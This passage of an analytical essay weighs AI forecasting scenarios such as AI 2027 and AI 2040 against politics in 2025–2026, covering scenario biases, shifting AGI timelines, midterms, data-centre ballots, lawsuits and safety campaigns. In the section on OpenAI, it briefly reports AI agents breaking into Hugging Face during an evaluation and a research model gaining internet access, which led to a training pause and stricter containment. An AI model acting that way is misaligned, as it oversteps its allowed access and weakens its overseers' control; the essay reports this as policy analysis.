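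1 − (0.90 × 0.95³) ≈ 0.23

A reader who knows only about the agreement between leaders will put the chance of a slowdown at 10%, less than half the true figure. The true figure would be lower if the four possible causes of a slowdown tended to occur together, for example after the same accident, but it could not fall below 10%.

The same scenario can therefore make readers too confident in one route and too pessimistic about the outcome. An official who makes both mistakes will spend too much time preparing for the committee meeting and too little on the courts or insurers. A story about three routes that will each probably fail has a weak plot, so authors have little reason to write one.

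Describing more routes can also distort readers' judgement. Scenario consultants often ask clients to imagine several futures in the hope of making them less overconfident. The psychologist Philip Tetlock tried this in research for a book published in 2005, asking political experts to work through ways Canada might break up. According to Econlib (2006), the probabilities they gave to all the possible outcomes added up to about 100% before the exercise and to 158% on average afterwards. The experts also raised their estimates for events that then did not happen.

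LeCompte, in *Expert Political Judgment*, a review named after Tetlock's book, adds that the effect was larger when a scenario had more detail or described change, and larger for specialists than for other educated people. It was strongest among "foxes", who draw on many ideas and usually forecast better than "hedgehogs", who explain most things with one big theory. When Tetlock pointed out that their figures didn't add up, hedgehogs tended to return to their original estimates, while foxes moved towards those they formed during the exercise. LeCompte says there is limited evidence that scenario exercises reduce accuracy.

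Tetlock and Lebow (2001), in *Poking Counterfactual Holes in Covering Laws*, found that experts with strong theoretical commitments were more likely to reject the idea that history had nearly gone another way. An AI scenario might therefore affect an open-minded expert most and have very little effect on an official who is already sure that AI is overhyped.

Like Tetlock's exercise, CFG's five futures for policymakers make it harder to fix on one story but let a reader find all of them quite likely, because they have no probabilities. It may help to make people check that their probabilities add up. Collins, in *Better forecasting*, describes a project that gave forecasters less than an hour of training a year. One version taught them to develop scenarios and to make the probabilities of all the options add up to 100%. He calls this training a rare exception, because attempts to teach people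 out of their biases generally fail. Axios' *A new science of prediction* (2020) reported on researchers who wanted to combine scenario planning with numerical forecasts for similar reasons.

### The date in the title

The most memorable detail in *AI 2027* is its date. When the team began its first draft in January 2024, Kokotajlo's median forecast for AGI was 2027. By February 2025 he had moved it to 2028, mainly because of work by Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic on how much AI systems still had to learn after mastering existing tests. The team kept 2027 in the title when it published the story that April.

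AI 2027 kept its date for two reasons. Kokotajlo still considered 2027 the single most likely year, and changing the date would have been "annoying", as Scott Alexander admitted on Astral Codex Ten. The team considered moving everything back by a year, but decided that this would take a lot of time and hardly affect the implications. Alexander subtitled his post "Or maybe 2028, it's complicated" and suggests reading the story as what would happen if AI progressed faster than in about 80% of the futures the team could imagine.

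The most likely year for AGI to arrive can still be unlikely. If 2027 has a 20% chance and no other year has more than 15%, 2027 is the best single guess, but AGI will probably arrive in some other year.

Setting the story a year later might have affected its politics more than the team thought. The committee would vote in October 2028, in the last weeks of a presidential campaign, when the president would have other worries besides China. With Lifland's median of 2031, the decision would probably fall to the next president.

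Both men later changed their forecasts several times. The first five rows come from AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, and the last applies a shift the team announced in its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's median for AGI | Lifland's median for AGI |
|---|---|---|
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
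| July–August 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 |

In January 2026, several newspapers reported that the forecast had slipped. A Guardian story, reprinted in the Irish Examiner as *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*, said Kokotajlo had "rolled back his timeline for AI doom". He had moved his forecast back by roughly two and a half years, but AI Futures Project objected that the Guardian, the Independent, the Washington Post and the Daily Mirror had exaggerated the change by comparing its old most likely year with new medians. These papers had also treated a figure based on Lifland's assumptions as Kokotajlo's view. Some articles implied that the team had once been confident about 2027.

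The team accepted part of the blame because it had not displayed its medians prominently. It added a clarification to the scenario's introduction in November 2025, more than seven months after publication. By then, far more people had seen the title than the footnote that gave the medians.

Three months after the newspaper stories, the forecasts moved the other way because AI systems had improved at programming faster than the team expected. Kokotajlo's median for the full automation of coding went from late 2029 to mid-2028. In the summer of 2026, AI Futures Project brought the dates slightly closer again and explained that its forecasts now assume AI advances as fast as is technically feasible, with no government slowing it down. The published dates therefore do not account for the kind of decision that *AI 2027* and *AI 2040* depend on.

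There is far less evidence of how officials understood the date. Axios reports that Vance read the scenario, but not whether he took 2027 as a deadline, a best guess or just a title. An official who took it as a deadline might well stop listening once 2027 passes without superintelligence, even though the authors thought it would probably arrive later.

### What a concrete story can expose

The *AI 2027* team says it wrote so concretely partly because exact claims let people check years later who was right, whereas a prediction that AI will "transform society in the coming years" can never be wrong. Writing out the whole story also made the team notice questions they had overlooked, the same benefit they expect from scenario scrutiny. Lifland says in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that few good scenarios tried to play events all the way through.

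Tversky and Kahneman, whose experiments provide much of the case against detailed scenarios, also give a reason to value detail. A forecast of 6% to 9% inflation is less likely to be right than one of 3% to 12%, but it may be more useful. They think scenarios are good for stimulating the imagination and showing that an outcome is possible, but warn against using them as the main way to estimate probabilities.

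Kokotajlo's 2021 story shows how concreteness helps readers judge a scenario. Kokotajlo expected American controls on chip exports in mid-2024 and AI success at the board game Diplomacy in 2025, but both came in late 2022. In the story, a flood of AI propaganda also paralyses governments, which had not happened when Alexander reviewed it in April 2025. Because the story had dates and details, Alexander could identify these errors, and readers could judge whether he was right to call it a success overall.

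AI Futures Project has graded *AI 2027* in the same way. In the summer of 2026, it estimated that AI was progressing at 70–90% of the speed in the story. The story's largest numerical error was about how important the public would consider AI, as measured by a survey, although the team suspects that it chose a poor survey. The team also concluded that China's leaders had not yet merged the country's AI projects, which they do in the story in mid-2026. Both errors are about people rather than machines, as was the one about propaganda. Three errors are weak evidence, and Kokotajlo did foresee the export controls, a political decision, but the errors are a reason to trust the story's technical forecasts more than its account of who will do what.

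Some parts of the story may never be checkable. If no Oversight Committee ever meets, nobody will learn whether it would have voted 6–4. Officials who read *AI 2027* in 2025 also had to judge it before most of the evidence came in. LeCompte notes that people who use forecasts rarely look up a forecaster's record and instead rely on cues such as fame or the amount of detail, which may even be associated with lower accuracy. The details that will let a critic catch a mistake in 2028 can make the story more convincing before then.

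Authors could reduce this problem by publishing a probability for each main choice and the most likely alternatives next to the story. They could also borrow the wording that worked in the health survey. They could ask officials in how many of 100 futures with AI this advanced a committee makes the decision, and who makes it in the rest, instead of asking how likely the committee's vote is. The survey's question about heart attacks was much simpler, so the wording might help less with forecasts about AI.

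## What the scenarios leave out, checked against 2025 and 2026

*AI 2027* and *AI 2040* describe politics as well as technology, and the events of 2025 and 2026 offer a partial check on the politics. Because AI attracts so much attention, the check needs a strict standard. This section counts people as having changed the course of AI only if a company trained, released or built something different because of what they did. Polls, speeches and lawsuits that haven't had that effect count only as pressure.

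### Voters and data centres

On 3 November 2026 Democrats won both houses of the US Congress. Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, calls it by some measures the party's best result since Watergate, but doesn't think AI decided people's votes outside some local races and ballot measures. Newsroom America's *Democrats Win AI Mandate in Midterms* (2026) summarises a similar view from Casey Newton of the newsletter Platformer, who thinks voters punished Republicans over high prices, the conflict with Iran and corruption, as well as the administration's support for the technology industry. The Information's *Six Ways the Blue Wave Could Shake Up AI, Crypto and Tech* attributes more of the result to voters' anxiety about AI.

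Opinion polls can support either view. *The AI factions* (Gage, 2026) cites an NBC exit poll in which 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote. Yet *Was this the AI election?* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that fewer than 0.5% named either as their most important issue in an October poll by the New York Times and Siena. The Siena poll let people name any issue, and a voter who would answer "prices" might still call AI a major factor when a pollster brings it up. In *AI 2027*, 20% of Americans name AI as the country's most important problem by October 2027, so concern would have to grow very fast to match the story.

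Campaign spending gives a better idea of how much AI mattered. Public First, a network that has money from Anthropic and wants binding rules for AI companies, backed candidates in both parties. Of the nine candidates Gage names, all four Democrats won and four of the five Republicans lost. In one Florida district, the AI industry's network backed the Democrat, who beat the Republican that Public First supported. A candidate's party seems to have mattered much more than which side of the AI debate paid for the advertisements.

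Voters had a more direct effect on data centres, going against the industry in 40 of 41 local ballot measures, almost half of them in Ohio. Merchant (2026), in *A generative election*, cites the examples of Edgewater, Florida, which voted to put a ban in its city charter, and Perry, Ohio, which set financial and operating limits on data-centre companies that want tax breaks. Texas also elected a governor, Gina Hinojosa, who had campaigned for an immediate moratorium on new data centres.

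The local measures limit what companies can build in those places, but their effect on AI as a whole is uncertain. Hashim quotes Goldman Sachs's warning that short-term moratoria could affect about 45% of the data-centre capacity planned in the United States. Newton points out that companies can move to other states or countries. In *How Democrats’ midterm gains could reshape the political landscape for AI*, Revell (2026) reports that analysts expect AI spending to stay high in 2027.

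Aschenbrenner's growth rates give a rough idea of the possible delay. Suppose computing power and the efficiency of algorithms each triple in a year, for a ninefold gain overall. Tripling computing power means adding two units for every one that exists. If moratoria block 45% of the addition for a year, then

growth in computing power = 1 + (0.55 × 2) = 2.1

overall gain = 2.1 × 3 = 6.3

Companies that progress ninefold a year would make up the difference in about two months. The delay would be shorter if the companies moved projects abroad, and longer if the bans lasted for years or if a shortage of computing power also slowed research on algorithms. In *AI 2027*, the committee's vote to slow down causes a four-month delay.

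Progress has sped up in the meantime. *Will Democrats splinter on AI?* (Irwin, Hashim and Ford, 2026) includes an estimate by METR, a group that evaluates AI models, that the pace of AI improvement at Anthropic had doubled in a year, largely because AI was speeding up the company's own work. The same briefing reports that technology shares fell after the election on fears of slower construction.

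The local votes also bear on Douthat's disagreement with Kokotajlo about who can say no to AI. Many of the people who control land have now tried to slow AI down, as Douthat expected. Governments would have to override towns like Edgewater to create the special zones that Kokotajlo predicted.

### Lawsuits by the states

Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, after Florida sued in June. According to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Tech Policy Press, 2026), they allege that the company presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. OpenAI says it has built industry-leading protections for different ages.

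California's November suit against OpenAI concerns an incident closer to the dangers in *AI 2027*. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. California alleges that the break-in was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI* (2026).

These cases have only added pressure so far, since they have had little time to produce a ruling, but they could matter more later. According to Newsroom America's summary, Newton recalls that Congress never passed meaningful rules for social media and left most regulation to judges and juries. The courts in *AI 2027* have no time to act between the leak and the vote, but a state that sued in 2026 could have a settlement or a court order by then.

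### Decisions inside OpenAI

OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October 2026, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. According to the company's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), its frontier training now runs without live internet access, and a central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of a halt order. These restrictions may matter more than the eleven-day pause because they remain in force.

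OpenAI made the decision in response to an AI's behaviour. The suit by eight states came about two weeks after the pause ended, so it cannot have been a cause. Florida's suit and the reaction to the Hugging Face break-in came earlier and may have made OpenAI more cautious, but only its internal discussions could show by how much.

OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, the company's safety chief, said the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. Shelving a model keeps it from the public, but researchers may still use it inside the company. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain keeps Agent-2 secret and uses it to build the next model.

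Axios' *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (2026) reports that many employees no longer believe their companies can safely release their strongest internal models. Some think the problem is fixable, while others want training to stop. Employees are also debating whether to keep future models for internal use only. Anthropic replied that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that the company may slow down.

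This debate also puts pressure on the companies, but from people whose work they still need. Aschenbrenner told Patel that employees would lose their power once AI could do their jobs. If AI is speeding up Anthropic's research as much as METR estimates, that point may be getting closer.

| Event | Who acted | Effect on AI development by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Midterm elections | Voters, mostly for other reasons | None yet; the new Congress takes office in January |
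| Local data-centre measures | Voters in at least 38 places | Limits on building there, though companies can go elsewhere |
| State lawsuits | Attorneys general | No established effect |
| Training pause | OpenAI, after a model gained internet access | Eleven days without training its most capable models; stricter containment |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | OpenAI, after poor results in alignment tests | No release of that model |
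| Debate over releases | Employees of OpenAI and Anthropic | No established effect |

Company leaders made the clearest changes to the models themselves, much as the scenarios would lead readers to expect. But OpenAI acted under its own rules, rather than on a president's order or after a joint committee vote. In *AI 2027*, the safety staff's role is to warn others, and no company drops a release because the model failed its tests.

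### The dispute over the inside route

AI safety campaigners disagree about whether they have relied too much on persuading officials and companies. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* credits this approach with President Biden's 2023 order on AI, Britain's AI Security Institute and parts of the European Union's AI Act. President Trump then rescinded the order, and the EU moved to weaken and delay the Act. This approach therefore also depends on voters, who can replace the officials campaigners have persuaded.

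Alex McCoy of the advocacy group Humans First argues in Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* that the movement should broaden because safety advocates cannot match the industry's money on their own. He expects Congress to legislate on AI one way or another and thinks organised groups will shape the result, so he would join forces with people who worry about jobs, surveillance, children and data centres. *AI 2027* gives no deciding role in its ending to customers, workers, investors or voters, who, according to the article, have the most leverage over large companies.

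The policy writer Anton Leicht opposes a popular movement, but he doesn't defend relying on expert briefings either. He argues in *AI Safety Policy Can't Go On Like This* that such briefings worked in 2023 because politicians knew they did not understand AI. He thinks repeated meetings between safety advocates and Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, led to the national AI institute and an international summit. By 2025, in Leicht's view, politicians believed they already understood AI, and the experts had a reputation for taking sides.

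He warns against what he calls "poisoned wins", such as an alliance with environmentalists against data centres. Safety advocates would get the blame for every unpopular part of the resulting law, and would have less credibility left for the decisions that matter most. He also expects the legislation to leave out extinction risk in favour of the concerns that draw crowds. McCoy answers that it will be left out anyway if safety advocates stay away from politics.

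The midterms went against two of Leicht's expectations. In 2025 he saw little hope that Democrats would make AI safety a priority in 2026 or 2028, but Hashim reports that they have repeatedly called AI a top priority. Leicht also thought it very unlikely that legislation in Texas would affect how superintelligence arrives. Texas has now elected a governor who wants to stop data centre construction, although she has not yet done so.

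But the results also support some of his worries. A ban on data centres does nothing to make a model safer. Because most of Public First's Republicans lost, support for AI rules in Congress may come to depend on one party. Felix de Simone, an organiser at PauseAI US, which wants a mass movement, told Transformer that his side must avoid the kind of polarisation that developed over climate change in America.

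A movement's leaders also cannot control everyone who agrees with them. In April 2026 someone threw a Molotov cocktail at the home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Police arrested a man who had reportedly posted on PauseAI's public Discord server, and the group condemned the attack. Cathy Rogers of Social Change Lab, a British organisation that studies protest movements, told Transformer that radicals can bring attention to a cause or discredit all of it. Her organisation found that Insulate Britain's roadblocks were unpopular but raised the profile of home insulation, which helped more moderate groups win policy changes.

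Speed is another difficulty. Joseph Miller, who leads PauseAI UK, takes hope from the British campaign against slavery, which took twenty years, from 1787 to 1807, to end the slave trade. If superintelligence follows two years after fully automated coding, as in Lifland's median forecast, a movement that starts once coding is automated will be far too late. Local campaigns against data centres have moved much faster, but they had a narrower aim.

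### ControlAI and hundreds of legislators

Efforts to persuade officials can address ordinary legislators as well as a president or a committee of ten. The campaign group ControlAI does this through its Direct Institutional Plan, which reaches legislators by cold email and briefs them on superintelligence and extinction. Alfour (2026), in *The Spectre haunting the “AI Safety” Community*, says the group briefed more than 150 British lawmakers in little over a year, and that 112 had supported its campaign for binding regulation by February 2026.

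Alfour, who originated the plan, says other experts told him politicians could not hear about such subjects, and some advised him to talk about current issues instead. He thinks most politicians and members of the public have never heard the argument.

By his figures, up to three-quarters of the lawmakers who were briefed gave their support. Those who agree to a briefing are probably more receptive than their colleagues, and backing a campaign is much easier for a legislator than voting against their own party. Nobody has shown that the programme changes what any company trains, but it is evidence against the idea that only a small inner circle will take superintelligence seriously.

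The head of the think tank CeSIA makes a similar case in *The current bottleneck is political will, not research*, an essay about the world's 100 to 1,000 most influential policymakers and the people around them. The writer estimates that most of them have never had a serious conversation about catastrophic risk, and thinks a president's opinions are roughly the average of his advisers', so campaigners also have to persuade staff, ministers and leading journalists. Even a good law achieves little if the officials in charge don't want to enforce it.

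According to the essay, 40 members of Congress, about 7%, have publicly discussed AGI or loss of control, but only about three would push for safety even if it harmed their own interests. One meeting is also unlikely to achieve much, according to the essay. In a study of ten-minute doorstep conversations, among the best methods of persuasion available, attitudes moved by only about 0.08 standard deviations. Campaigners therefore need to repeat the message, preferably through several independent people.

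The same writer objects that the framework behind *AI 2040*'s plans treats political will as fixed, when campaigners could increase it. A backbench legislator has far less influence than a president, but a few hundred legislators can pass a law and could give a future president a reason to want a deal with China.

### Which dangers move the public to act

Social Change Lab argued in Waging Nonviolence (2025) that local protests about AI had not yet joined into a movement like the one on climate. In March 2026 it published a randomised trial of what might persuade people to take part. The researchers measured how willing 3,467 British adults were to act after reading about harms from AI. The trial covered eleven harms.

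| Harm | Score on the index of willingness to act |
|---|---|
| Environmental damage | 100 |
| Job losses | 58 |
| Harm to relationships | 38 |
| Human extinction | 14 |

Extinction scored lowest of the eleven subjects. The most effective subject scored exactly 100, so the index appears to be relative, and a score of 14 does not mean that 14% of people would act. More than a quarter of participants signed a real petition for AI regulation. Anger predicted action, but anxiety did not. Reading about AI in warfare raised concern about extinction more than reading about extinction did, perhaps because people can picture how a war would kill them.

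Signing a petition is still a small commitment. The lab acknowledged in its Manifund funding proposal, *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, that messages that work in an experiment might fail in a real campaign.

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) had tested messages on 1,063 people and also found existential risk the weakest subject, in every demographic group. Jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise people in that test, whereas job losses did only moderately well in the British trial.

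Trippenbach and colleagues use *AI 2027* as an example of a text that won media attention without automatically leading to action. They say people find exponential growth hard to grasp, so a story that depends on it feels unrealistic. A scenario for voters might therefore work better with a data centre next to a school than with a vote on Agent-4. ControlAI's lawmakers, however, gave their support after hearing about extinction. If both results hold up, a scenario's intended readers should affect which danger it describes, as well as who appears in it.

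### Whether the omissions are reasonable

Scenarios normally leave out people who are unlikely to affect the outcome, and the reason for leaving them out should hold for any audience. Leaving people out because they are not the intended readers makes the forecast worse. An author who thinks a group is unlikely to affect the outcome can say why, and readers can then check that reason against events.

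*AI 2027* explains why Congress can't stop OpenBrain. The new Congress will soon test that judgement, because it will sit throughout 2027, when the story's main events take place. Hashim expects it to pass a law in the first few months of the year requiring testing and approval of the most powerful models. Trump could veto the bill, although Hashim thinks he might sign it. Under such a law, a company like OpenBrain might need permission for Agent-4 before any Oversight Committee existed. The scenario will look more accurate if legislators only hold hearings. Senator Ed Markey has joked that Democrats will issue a huge number of subpoenas, which are most of what Congress contributes in the story.

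*AI 2027* is less justified in giving the wider public so little power. Trippenbach and colleagues cite research suggesting that elites and institutions determine policy mainly when the public pays little attention to an issue. In the scenario, the committee can ignore the public even when AI is voters' main concern, which is believable only because events move so fast.

Local voters are harder still to dismiss, because a town can vote on one building site without understanding superintelligence or defying a president. Their omission is partly excusable in *AI 2027*, which came out long before the ballot measures of November 2026. *AI 2040* appeared only four months before them, and when Alexander introduced it he mentioned data-centre bans as a proposal to measure against Plan A. This suggests another motive for the omission, since authors who recommend a plan may leave out people who want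 a different one.

*AI 2040* tells readers much more about what the president does than about how campaigners, unions or legislators could get such a president elected. Voters choose the president, so the authors clearly think the public matters. The best explanation for the gap is that the story is meant for officials, who can use a plan that begins in the White House. An organiser would need to know what to do in the years before that president takes office.

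All of these events come before the scenarios' main decisions. Voters and courts may still have no time to act during an intelligence explosion, as the scenarios suggest. But slower institutions can set limits in advance. If Edgewater's ban survives until October 2027, it will apply without another vote, even if a committee in Washington is deciding that week whether to slow down.
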